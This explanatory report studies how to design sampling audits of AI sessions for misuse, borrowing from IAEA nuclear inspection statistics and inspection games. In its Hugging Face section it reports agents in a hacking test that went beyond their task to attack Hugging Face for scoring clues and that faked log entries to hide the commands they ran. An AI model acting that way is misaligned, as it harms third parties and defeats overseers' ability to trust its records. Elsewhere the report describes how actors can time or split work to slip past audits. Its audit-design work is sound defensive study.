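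To recover the advantage, the provider would have to link the accounts, perhaps by payment details or network address, and let the auditor draw the linked group as one unit. The provider can link accounts only as well as it can identify their users, and wrong links would expose unrelated people's work. Animal-health inspectors similarly choose a unit based on where they expect the disease to be. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agriculture department, applies the same reasoning to animals within a group and to farms or other premises within a zone.

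The two methods also intrude on privacy differently. Sampling a random 1% of sessions exposes about 91,000 accounts, usually one session each, while sampling a random 1% of accounts exposes only 5,000 but shows reviewers a full month of each customer's work. Which is worse is a matter of judgement, though a full month reveals far more about a person than one session does.

### The Hugging Face attack

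The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an extreme case of clustering. Three outside researchers investigated it and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, began exchanging messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

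During the attack, one agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July, agents broke into its servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face had shut them out by the end of 13 July. The share of agents on the message board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that a method of reading Hugging Face's files worked. The number of dangerous sessions can therefore rise by hundreds within a day, which a planning rate based on earlier months would not predict.

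If each agent's run counts as a session, a random 1% of runs would almost certainly have included some of the 700. If there were 30,000 runs, a random sample of about 130 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the 700 had been scattered among the invented provider's 10 million sessions, the auditor would have needed only about 43,000 for the same chance. But an auditor who drew 1% of OpenAI's experiments or internal accounts might have had only about a 1% chance of choosing the one with those runs. An auditor who read every run that was active on one randomly chosen day in July would have had about a 10% chance of picking 11, 12 or 13 July. None of these audits would have stopped the attack if the auditor had drawn the sample at the end of the month.

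A reviewer who drew one of the 700 runs would probably have recognised the danger from that run alone, because, according to METR, the agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This case therefore supports sampling sessions, at least where the record includes an agent's reasoning.

Understanding what had happened was much harder, because the researchers found messages and short extracts difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. To work out how the agents had cooperated, they mainly traced which agents had written and read the messages.

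Reading so much together was also expensive. The investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and cost about $400,000 in AI processing, or roughly $300 per transcript. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

The transcripts also show the risk of sampling anything smaller than a session, such as single commands. In about 7% of them, agents had faked some entries, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The faked entries METR found were small, obvious tests. The steps an agent took to set up the deception were visible elsewhere in its transcript, but a reviewer who sampled only the faked command would have missed them.

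Once METR's researchers had the records, they drew their own random sample of 30 agents' transcripts and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The estimated share is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%. Thirty transcripts were enough for a rough estimate because the behaviour was so common.

They also drew 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. An auditor who doubts that a provider's list of sessions is complete could similarly draw random entries from billing records or network logs and ask the provider to produce the session behind each one.

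## Planning for actors who choose how few sessions to use

An actor with a harmful project can often choose how many sessions to spread it across. Using fewer sessions makes the audit less likely to sample any of them, but each one then does more of the work and is easier to recognise as harmful. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because a country could empty a few containers of plutonium or take a little from hundreds. The inspectors plan for whichever method they would be least likely to detect.

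### How the IAEA sets its targets

The operator of a nuclear plant gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors measure a random sample of the items to check that nothing is missing. To plan the sample, they need to know how much missing material would matter, which items are similar enough to group together, and what probability of detection to aim for.

The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". The definition allows for the material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while making the device.

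| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The amounts in the last two rows are larger because a bomb-maker would have to process these materials further.

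Inspectors then divide the items into strata, which are groups with similar physical and chemical characteristics, and sample each stratum separately. Ideally, large and small containers go in different strata.

The glossary splits detection probability into two parts. Selection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one tampered item, and identification probability is the chance that a measurement reveals the tampering. The common targets are 20%, 50% and 90%, which the IAEA calls low, medium and high. Inspectors put the target into the simple sample-size formula. Because that formula assumes perfect measurement, the achieved probability may be lower than the target, according to the glossary.

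A 20% target may be enough for the IAEA because it aims to deter diversion as well as detect it. Under the rule that Karamuk and colleagues give, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter if the loss is at least four times the gain, and a government caught diverting plutonium may lose far more than that.

### Finding the worst number of items

Bevill and colleagues set out the calculation for one stratum. A diverter wants to take an amount *M*, usually one significant quantity, from *N* items that each contain an amount *x*. The diverter takes *M*/*r* from each of *r* items, so each of those items is missing a share *q* = *M*/(*xr*).

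Inspectors treat an item as tampered with if its measured content is too far below the declared content. If the instrument's typical error is a share δ of the content, the threshold is 3δ below the declared amount. The chance of identifying a tampered item is then:

1 − Φ[(3δ − *q*)/((1 − *q*)δ)]

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve to the left of the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. With a δ of 5%, the threshold is 15% below the declared amount. Inspectors would identify an item with 30% missing almost every time, one with 15% missing half the time, and one with 5% missing about 2% of the time.

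Taking less from each item makes tampering harder to identify, but the diverter then has to tamper with more items, so the sample is more likely to include one. The full calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution and gives a result close to the earlier formula for imperfect reviewers, 1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)^*r*, except that the sensitivity *s* now depends on *r*.

Bevill and colleagues apply this to an invented enrichment plant. One stratum has 600 cylinders, each holding 8,000 kg of natural uranium, and the significant quantity is 10,000 kg. Inspectors measure 40 cylinders with an instrument whose typical error is 15%, 20 with one whose error is 5%, and 4 with one whose error is 0.2%. The table shows the formulas' results for several values of *r*. In every row, inspectors identify the tampering with the most precise instrument.

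| Cylinders tampered with | Missing from each | Identified by the 15% instrument | Identified by the 5% instrument | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 99.9% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 31% | 9% | 100% | 17% |
| 6 | 21% | 2% | 93% | 21% |
| 14 | 9% | 0.4% | 9% | 13% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 30% |

As the diverter takes from more cylinders, the detection probability dips twice, each time because the loss from each cylinder has become too small for one of the instruments to detect. The lower dip is to 13.2%, at about 14 cylinders, and inspectors give the plan that rating because they assume the diverter will find the dip too. If they had considered only a diverter who takes as much as possible from as few cylinders as possible, they would have rated the plan at 20%.

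### What happens when the amounts are unequal

This calculation assumes that all items in a stratum start with the same amount of material (equal mass) and that the diverter takes the same amount from every tampered item (equal diversion). Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) write in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* that the IAEA assumes equal diversion to keep the mathematics simple, on the grounds that unequal amounts would not drastically change the detection probability.

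*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical pond with 2,000 used fuel assemblies of 96 pins each, from which a diverter needs 384 pins to obtain 8 kg of plutonium. The best instrument can identify an assembly with one pin missing, the second needs about 30% of the pins to be missing, and the third can identify only an empty assembly. Suppose inspectors make 97 measurements with the best instrument, 162 with the second and 59 with the third. If the diverter takes the same number of pins from each targeted assembly, and chooses the number that is hardest to detect, the inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion. If the diverter instead takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10, the chance rises to 91%.

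Krieger and colleagues also calculated an 85% chance for the same theft if inspectors used the instruments in a different order. Joyce and colleagues traced that figure to an error and proved that the order makes no difference.

In this example, the equal-diversion assumption makes the plan look worse than it is, but it can also make a plan look better than it is. Joyce and colleagues' formula gives only a 45% chance of detection if the diverter takes 95 pins from each of four assemblies and 4 from a fifth, again 384 in total. Under equal diversion, the diverter would have to take 95 pins from the fifth assembly too, and the second instrument could then identify it. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested the equal-diversion assumption with simulated inspections and found "significant complexity" in how well measurements detect items with only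 part of their material missing.

When items' contents vary, a diverter can tamper with fewer items by choosing the fullest, which can make detection much less likely. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) models a diverter who empties as few items as possible. In the enrichment plant, each of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium contains 60 kg of uranium-235, so a diverter who wants 75 kg has to tamper with at least two. If one cylinder contained 75 kg, it would be enough on its own. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 cylinders, so the detection probability would be 8.8%, compared with at least 15.5% when all the cylinders are equal.

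### Splitting the amount between strata

A diverter can also combine material from several strata. The aggregate detection probability is the chance that inspectors detect tampering in at least one of them. To calculate it, Bevill and colleagues multiply the chances of missing the tampering in each stratum and subtract the product from one. They then search for the split of material across strata that makes this probability lowest.

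In the enrichment plant, the worst split takes 0.202 of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and 0.798 from the enriched uranium. The detection probabilities are 2.6% and 8.8% respectively, so the aggregate probability is 1 − 0.974 × 0.912, or 11.2%. The enriched share is 59.8 kg, just under the contents of one cylinder. Taking the full 75 kg from the enriched stratum would mean tampering with a second cylinder, so the diverter takes the rest from the depleted uranium.

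The worst split includes no natural uranium, although that stratum has the lowest detection probability of the three on its own. Extra measurements of natural uranium would raise the stratum's detection probability above 13.2% but leave the plant's at 11.2%. Inspectors can therefore waste effort by adding measurements to the stratum with the lowest detection probability.

Splitting can also weaken a plan that looks strong. In a plutonium example with four strata, each stratum has a detection probability of at least 90.8%, but splitting lowers the aggregate to 84.6%. Bevill and colleagues found this only when they searched in small enough steps. Larger steps skip some of the worst splits, so any resulting error overstates the plan's detection probability.

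Krieger and colleagues found the same problem in a pond that contained two classes of fuel. They planned for a 90% chance of detection in each class, but the chance was only 88.1% if a diverter took 2 kg of plutonium from one class and 6 kg from the other. Seven extra measurements in each class restored the 90% chance for every split in whole kilograms, but for a split of 4.5 kg and 3.5 kg it was 89.8%.

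### The same choice with AI sessions

Suppose a harmful project requires a fixed amount of help from an agent, and the actor can get it in 5, 50 or 500 sessions. The invented provider's auditor reads 300,000 sessions, which is 3% of the month's total. The sensitivities in the table are also invented, and assume that reviewers are less likely to recognise a session as harmful when it does less of the work.

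| Sessions used | Share of the project in each | Sensitivity | Average number of these sessions in the sample | Average number recognised | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blatant | 20% | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 13% |
| 50 moderate | 2% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 500 mild | 0.2% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.3 | 26% |

The auditor should rate this audit at 13%. When the sample is small, the chance of catching the actor depends mostly on the number of sessions multiplied by the sensitivity. That product is 4.5 for the blatant sessions, 15 for the moderate ones and 10 for the mild ones. Going from 5 sessions to 50 raises the actor's risk because the number of sessions grows tenfold while the sensitivity falls only threefold. Going from 50 to 500 lowers the risk because the number of sessions again grows tenfold but the sensitivity falls fifteenfold. If sensitivity fell exactly in proportion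 to the work done in each session, how the actor divided the work would hardly matter.

Better reviewers would barely help in the worst case, because the sample usually contains none of the actor's five sessions. Recognising every blatant session would raise the detection probability from 13% to 14%. Doubling the sample instead would raise it to 24%.

The next table shows what share of all sessions the auditor would have to read to meet the IAEA's targets.

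| Target | 5 blatant sessions | 50 moderate sessions | 500 mild sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 4.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 50% (medium) | 14% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| 90% (high) | 41% | 15% | 23% |

An auditor who doesn't know which division the actor will choose has to plan for the largest share in each row. A 3% sample therefore falls short of even the low target. The high target would require reading about 4.1 million sessions a month, and it is hard for nuclear inspectors to meet too. Krieger and colleagues calculated that a 90% chance of detection in a pond of 2,500 assemblies would require measuring 1,094 of them, or 44%. The measurements alone would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which they considered unrealistic.

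### Why the auditor has to search for the worst case

The worst case can fall between the ends of the range of session counts, although in the invented example it is at one end. Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.9 for any session that does at least a twentieth of the project, and 0.1 for any session that does less. If the work is split equally, the detection probability is 13% for 5 sessions and 78% for 500. An auditor who checked only those two session counts would report 13% as the worst case. But the probability is 42% for 20 sessions and only 6% for 21, because each session then does less than a twentieth of the project. Any rule under which reviewers ignore sessions below a certain level of seriousness can create a drop like this.

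The upper end of the range also matters. If an actor could divide the project into 5,000 sessions, each with a sensitivity of 0.0005, the detection probability would be 7%. Bevill and colleagues stop at the number of items in the stratum, or at some large number beyond which a diverter could not plausibly hide the tampering. An auditor of AI sessions would have to judge when dividing the work further becomes too slow or expensive to be worthwhile.

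A computer can check every possible number of sessions in moments, but finding out how sensitivity changes as each session does less is much harder. The auditor can plant sessions of several sizes, but estimates for the mildest ones will be imprecise. If reviewers recognise one of 50 planted sessions, the estimated sensitivity is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. For the actor with 500 mild sessions, that interval corresponds to a detection probability between 1% and 80%. Measuring a sensitivity of 2% to within 20% of its value would take about 4,800 planted sessions.

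The ranking of the three divisions also changes if one disguise covers all of an actor's sessions, because reviewers' misses are then no longer independent. If the chance of seeing through the disguise equals the sensitivity in the table, the detection probabilities become 13% for the blatant sessions, 23% for the moderate ones and 2% for the mild ones, which makes the mild sessions the worst case. For 500 similar sessions from one actor, a shared disguise may be a more realistic assumption than independent misses, so an auditor should calculate the worst case both ways.

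### Spreading work across providers

An actor can also split a project between companies, as a diverter can split a theft between strata. Suppose five providers like the invented one each read 3% of their sessions, and the actor runs 10 of the 50 moderate sessions at each. The chance that at least one provider catches something is still 36%, because each session is as likely to be read and recognised as before.

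When a project splits 50 sessions evenly among five providers, each provider has only a 9% chance of catching it. If all five had planned for a project of 50 sessions, each would think it had a 36% chance. Someone has to set the planning number for all the providers together and calculate their combined chance of detection. A provider that finds one of its 10 sessions can't trace the other 40 unless the companies share what they know.

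Reviewers may also find the sessions harder to recognise when they can see only a fifth of the project. If this lowered the sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that any of the five would catch something would fall from 36% to 14%.

Unequal audits are a bigger weakness. If four of the five providers read 3% of their sessions and the fifth reads 0.3%, the average is still about 2.5%, but an actor who ran all 50 sessions at the fifth would have a 4% chance of being caught. If the actor could do the same work with a model that nobody audits, such as one running on the actor's own computers, the chance would be zero. Good audits elsewhere might then only lead the actor to switch to that model.

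Bevill and colleagues suggest that inspectors could move measurements between strata to raise the overall chance of detection. A regulator could similarly require every company to review the same percentage of its sessions, provided that reviewers at the different companies are about equally sensitive. This would give the same protection everywhere against a project that uses a fixed number of sessions, though protection would be uneven against dangerous use that makes up a fixed share of sessions.

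The IAEA can more easily plan across sites because it inspects many facilities in the same country. It sometimes inspects two or more at about the same time so that they can't lend each other material to be counted twice. Researchers are also extending the calculations beyond single strata. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* (Annadevula and Aghara, 2022) does this for a whole facility. To plan across AI providers, one body would need to sample from every major provider or at least receive their results.

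### What does not carry over from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors check their measurements against a declaration. If someone diverts 8 kg of plutonium, a precise enough measurement of the right items will show that it is missing. Nobody declares in advance how much dangerous help an AI session contains, so a reviewer has nothing to compare the session with and has to judge what the user was trying to do.

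A fixed total is also a less reliable assumption for AI use. Someone diverting nuclear material who takes less from one item has to take more from another to reach 8 kg, but an AI user can need fewer sessions by doing part of the work by hand, finding part of it in a book, or learning enough from early sessions. A real project may therefore use fewer sessions than the auditor assumed. Failed attempts and repeated questions can raise the number, which makes the project easier to detect.

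Fuel assemblies and cylinders are also easy to count, and the operator can't create thousands more by dividing one. Sessions are different because each provider defines them. If one provider closes sessions after an hour of inactivity and another keeps them open for a week, the same project might count as 30 sessions at the first and 3 at the second. The auditor could count actions or hours of agent work instead, but actors could divide those differently too.

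Physical measurement gives inspectors a better idea of how sensitive their checks are. Krieger and colleagues took their instruments' thresholds from field trials on several types of fuel, but their calculation leaves out dummy pins that give off a signal like that of real fuel. Joyce and colleagues note that identification can also depend on the inspector's judgement, but when they replaced the sharp thresholds with bell-curve errors, the detection probability in the unequal example changed only from 91% to 92%. In the invented AI example, uncertainty about sensitivity to mild sessions can move the result from 1% to 80%.

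AI auditors also have no agreed equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity", which is itself unsettled. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) recounts that an expert advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, has argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth.

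Such a cut in the significant quantity would greatly change how inspectors rate their plans. For the pond of 2,500 assemblies, Krieger and colleagues also considered a smaller plan of 100 measurements, which has a 13% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, a diverter could get it by taking 24 pins from each of two assemblies, and the same plan would have a 2% chance of detecting the loss.

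### Could there be a significant quantity for AI help?

A significant quantity for AI would be the smallest amount of help that would let someone carry out a serious harm they could not otherwise have managed. Auditors would need to express it in sessions or another unit they can sample. As with nuclear materials, it would need several values, because breaking into a company and making a weapon require different kinds and amounts of help.

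For some kinds of misuse, experiments could provide an estimate of how few sessions an actor needs. A provider could ask testers of varying skill to break into practice computer systems with an agent's help and count how many sessions the successful ones used. If the most efficient tenth succeeded within 20 sessions, 20 would be a reasonable provisional value. The testers should be free to divide the work among sessions as they like, because their records would show how much each session contributed and could serve as planted cases for measuring sensitivity.

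The number of sessions needed would depend heavily on the person. Cochran reproduces estimates in which the plutonium required for a given explosion varies two- to threefold with the bomb-maker's technical capability. The range for AI help is probably much wider, since a beginner may need help with every step and an expert with only one. Planning for the expert could therefore mean planning for a single session. At a 3% sampling fraction and a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance of catching that session is 2.7%.

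The value would also go out of date, because a more capable agent can do more in each session. A project that once took 50 sessions might later take 5. In the invented example, if reviewers recognise these larger sessions as often as the blatant ones, the detection probability for the same audit falls from 36% to 13%. A regulator would have to repeat the experiments whenever a much more capable model came out.

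Even a rough estimate of how many sessions misuse takes would be useful for fraud or computer break-ins, where testers can count sessions and check the result against known cases. A shared estimate would let outsiders compare providers' audits and stop each company from choosing a number that makes its own audit look good. For weapons work, testers can't safely carry out the whole project, and one answer to an expert may matter more than a hundred to a beginner. Publishing a number of sessions for weapons work would probably make people trust the audit more than they should.

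## Planning for actors who time their activity, and keeping the draw unpredictable

An actor can also choose when to run the dangerous sessions. Suppose an operation fits inside one calendar week, and the auditor examines one week of each 13-week quarter. If the actor knows which week that is, they will pick one of the other twelve, and the audit will miss the operation. If the auditor chooses the week at random and keeps it secret, the chance of catching the operation is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The chance is lower if reviewers read only some of that week's sessions or fail to recognise the dangerous ones.

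Drawing the sample from the whole quarter's stored records removes this advantage. The invented provider handles about 30 million sessions a quarter, or 2.3 million a week. The table compares three auditors who each read 2.3 million sessions and make no mistakes.

| Dangerous sessions in the one-week operation | All of one week, which the actor knows | All of one week, secret and random | Same number of sessions, drawn from the whole quarter |
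|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 0% | 7.7% | More than 99.9% |

In the last column, every session has the same chance of selection no matter when it took place, so an actor can't lower that chance by picking a particular week. The auditor can also read much less. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 dangerous sessions, the auditor must read about 885,000 sessions drawn from the whole quarter, which is less than 40% of one week's traffic.

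### When timing helps again

The actor regains the advantage if the provider deletes records before the auditor draws from them. Suppose the provider keeps records for 30 days and the auditor draws on the last day of the quarter. If an actor finishes within the first two months, the audit can't select any of their sessions. If the auditor draws on a random day instead, a given session has about a 1 in 3 chance of still being on file.

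The auditor can close the gap by drawing at least once every 30 days. Alternatively, the provider could pick a random 3% of sessions as they happen, store those for longer and delete the rest on schedule. If the audit was going to cover only 3% of sessions anyway, this would not lower its chance of drawing a dangerous one. But reviewers who found something suspicious could no longer read the rest of the account's sessions.

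Timing also matters if reviewers look only at live traffic, because they miss anything that happens between reviews. It matters too if the harm comes before the audit. With a quarterly draw, for example, reviewers may find the record of a theft twelve weeks after the thief has sold the data.

More frequent draws can shorten the delay without requiring the auditor to read more sessions. An auditor who reads 1% of each week's sessions at the end of that week has the same chance of catching an operation as one who reads 1% of the quarter's sessions at the end of the quarter, but finds it weeks earlier. This is harder for nuclear inspectors, who would have to travel to each plant more often. Even weekly draws would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over within three days.

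### A two-week inspection game

When an auditor can watch only some of the time, each side has to guess what the other will do. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

In a small example, an auditor can run one live audit in either of two weeks, and it catches any operation under way that week. The actor can operate once, in either week, or not at all. A successful operation is worth 1 to the actor, getting caught is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The auditor loses whatever the actor gains.

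Let *p* be the chance that the auditor picks week 1, and suppose the actor can't tell whether an audit has taken place. Operating in week 1 succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and fails with probability *p*, so on average it is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. By the same reasoning, operating in week 2 is worth 2*p* − 1. The actor gains on average by operating in week 1 if *p* is below one half, and in week 2 if *p* is above one half. The auditor should therefore toss a fair coin, which makes both weeks worth 0, so the actor gains nothing on average from operating.

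The result changes if the actor can see whether the audit took place in week 1. If it did, the auditor has no audits left, and the actor can operate safely in week 2. If it didn't, the audit must come in week 2, and the actor does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth *p*, while operating immediately is still worth 1 − 2*p*. The auditor does best by making these payoffs equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. With any other *p*, the actor could gain more than 1/3 by choosing the better option.

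Seeing the audit therefore raises the actor's expected gain from 0 to 1/3. It also leads the auditor to save the audit for week 2 more than half the time, because an actor who has seen the only audit can then act without risk of being audited.

### Longer games and visible audits

The mathematician Melvin Dresher solved this kind of game for any number of weeks and audits, and von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended it. With *n* weeks, *m* audits and the payoffs above, an actor who sees every audit can expect to gain:

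C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* weeks out of *n*. For two weeks and one audit, the formula gives 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3 again. The table applies the formula to a 13-week quarter and compares the result with the gain when the actor can't see the audits, which is 1 − 2*m*/*n*, or zero if that is negative.

| Weeks audited out of 13 | Actor's expected gain, audits hidden | Actor's expected gain, audits visible |
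|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.14 |

With a single audit, an actor gains little from being able to see it, because the actor would probably succeed anyway. With seven hidden audits, the actor no longer benefits from operating, but one who can count the audits still gains by waiting until all seven have been used. The exact figures depend on the assumption that being caught is exactly as bad for the actor as success is good.

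An auditor who reads session records can hide an audit more easily than an inspector who arrives at a plant gate. But if the provider closes several accounts at once after each audit, the actors may work out when the audit took place.

Another solution is to drop the fixed number of audits and have the auditor decide independently each week, with a 7 in 13 chance of an audit. Past audits then give the actor no information about future ones, and the expected gain falls back to the value in the hidden column. The drawback is an uneven workload, usually between about 4 and 10 audits a quarter.

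Von Stengel's extension allows the actor to operate several times, with a different reward each time. In his example, an actor steals nuclear material in several thefts, and the last is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The auditor's best probability of auditing in any week depends only on the number of weeks and audits left and on how the penalty compares with the reward. The auditor doesn't need to know how many thefts have already succeeded, and normally wouldn't know about those in weeks without an audit. The result assumes that an audit never misses an operation under way and that the game ends when the auditor catches one.

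### Announcing the odds

An auditor can announce the chance of an audit in each week without revealing which week it will be. In the two-week game, if the actor can see when an audit happens, both sides choose at random, and the actor operates in week 1 with probability 1/3. On average, the actor succeeds in 4 out of 9 games, gets caught in 1 and does nothing in the other 4.

Now suppose the auditor publicly commits to a slightly more than 1/3 chance of auditing in week 1. Waiting is slightly better for the actor than operating immediately, so the actor always waits. The actor operates in week 2 if the audit has already happened, which is the case in about a third of games, and otherwise does nothing. Successful operations fall from 44% of games to about 33%, and the actor is never caught. Von Stengel finds the same pattern in longer games, where the actor behaves legally as long as any audits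 remain.

The actor has to believe the auditor's commitment. Once the actor has decided to wait, the auditor would prefer to skip the week 1 audit and save it for week 2. An actor who expects this will operate in week 1 after all. The auditor therefore needs a way to show that it chose the week at random, such as a public draw.

### Meeting a deadline or detecting early

If records survive, an audit can catch operations that started before it, so what matters is how long they run before they are caught. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied this delay for nuclear plants in the European Union. In one example, used reactor fuel is stored in sealed casks. A broken seal stays broken, so a later inspection can still find it, much as a reviewer can find an old session in stored records. Inspectors also take a full inventory at the end of each year, which Avenhaus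 and Krieger assume detects any theft missed earlier.

The inspector may aim to detect a theft within a critical time, such as the time it takes to turn the material into weapon parts, or to detect it as early as possible, with no deadline. These aims lead to different schedules. Suppose the inspector can make one perfect inspection, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and the critical time is one quarter. The table gives the best schedule for each aim and its result against a thief who picks the starting time that is worst for the inspector on that measure.

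| Aim | Chance of inspecting after quarter 1, 2 and 3 | Average time to detection | Chance of detection within one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the deadline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6 months | 33% |
| Detect as early as possible | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 5.5 months | 17% |

The second schedule detects a theft half a month sooner on average, but it halves the guaranteed chance of doing so within the critical time. Inspections rarely fall after the third quarter, because the inventory will soon reveal a theft that starts late, though not always within the critical time.

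Avenhaus and Krieger mostly aimed for early detection. They argued that governments might take weeks or months to respond to a theft, so a strict deadline would mean little in practice. For AI use, whether to aim for early detection or detection by a deadline depends on the harm. A fraud that takes money every day does more damage the longer it runs, so earlier detection is better. If someone is using an agent to plan an attack on a known date, detection the day after is almost worthless.

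If a thief can choose when to start, an inspector can expect to detect the theft sooner by making some inspection dates more likely than others. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the game for one perfect inspection at any number of possible dates. In a 13-week quarter with a possible inspection at the end of every week but the last, the best chance of inspecting rises from 1 in 12 after week 1 to 1 in 6 after week 7, then is 18% after week 8 and zero after that. A thief who picks the best time to start can then expect to go undetected for 5.1 weeks, compared with 6.5 weeks if all the dates are equally likely and 7 weeks if the thief knows that the inspection will come in the middle of the quarter.

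An AI auditor shouldn't copy this schedule directly. The schedule leaves the last five weeks without an inspection because the inventory at the end is certain to detect a theft. An audit by sampling can miss dangerous use, so an actor who knew the schedule could start in week 9 and might go undetected well into the next quarter.

### More inspections or better ones

Avenhaus and Krieger also calculated how the number of inspections and the chance that each one misses a theft affect the time to detection. They compared a thief who plans the whole year in advance with one who sees each inspection and can start just after it. For the second thief, the average time to detection over a year of length *T* is:

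*T* / [1 + *k*(1 − *β*)]

Here *k* is the number of inspections and *β* is the chance that a given inspection misses the theft. The proof covers up to three inspections, which can take place on any day.

| Inspections a year | Chance that each misses | Thief plans in advance | Thief sees inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 7.3 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 0% | 2.6 months | 4 months |
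| 2 | 50% | 5.2 months | 6 months |

Two inspections that each miss a theft half the time are as good as one perfect inspection against a thief who sees inspections, but the perfect inspection is better if the thief plans in advance, with an average delay before detection of 4.4 months instead of 5.2. Avenhaus and Krieger studied a similar choice for a store of 100 casks that can be inspected only at the end of a quarter. If the thief plans in advance, checking about 84 seals in one visit or 50 in each of two gives an average delay of six months. At five minutes a seal, the single visit would take seven hours, but a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for checking seals. Two smaller visits may therefore be easier to arrange, even though they involve more checks.

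In the same comparison, if the thief sees inspections and responds to them, the inspector gains nothing by choosing the dates at random and can announce them in advance. A single perfect inspection should come in the middle of the year. An inspection that misses the theft half the time should come after four months, because the thief is then more likely to start at once. If the thief can't adapt, keeping the date secret cuts the average time to detection from 6 months to 4.4.

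Further audits won't shorten the time to detection if the same disguise fools reviewers at every one.

### A company that knows the schedule

Companies can time their behaviour too. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that rates its AI system's fairness from 0 to 1 and reports the result to a regulator every six months for six years. In some of the 12 rounds, an auditor checks the true value and flags the report if the difference is too large to be statistical noise. The company may exaggerate by 0.05 in every round, exaggerate only in rounds without an audit, or exaggerate while basing its report on fewer cases.

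| Audit policy | Exaggerates in every round | Exaggerates only in unaudited rounds | Exaggerates and reports on fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Every third round | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Four rounds picked at random, which the company knows | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Every third round, at least 500 cases required | Caught | Missed | Caught |
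| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious result | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Every policy missed the company that was honest only when it expected an audit. Even the random schedule failed, because the company learned in advance which rounds the computer had picked. The policy of auditing more after a suspicious result never led to more audits, because no audit found anything suspicious.

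Reporting on fewer cases worked because it widened the auditor's margin for noise. When the reported value is near 0.5, the margin is about 0.03 for 1,000 cases but 0.10 for 100, so an exaggeration of 0.05 exceeds the margin only in the larger sample. Requiring at least 500 cases solves this, but it would also flag an honest company that has fewer to report.

The simulation has considerable limits. Burnat and Davidson wrote the company's strategies in advance instead of searching for the best ones, and the company didn't change its behaviour after getting caught. They chose the settings to fit published audits of social media platforms but used no actual company reports. They also assumed the auditor would learn the exact truth in every audited round, which no reviewer of AI sessions could do.

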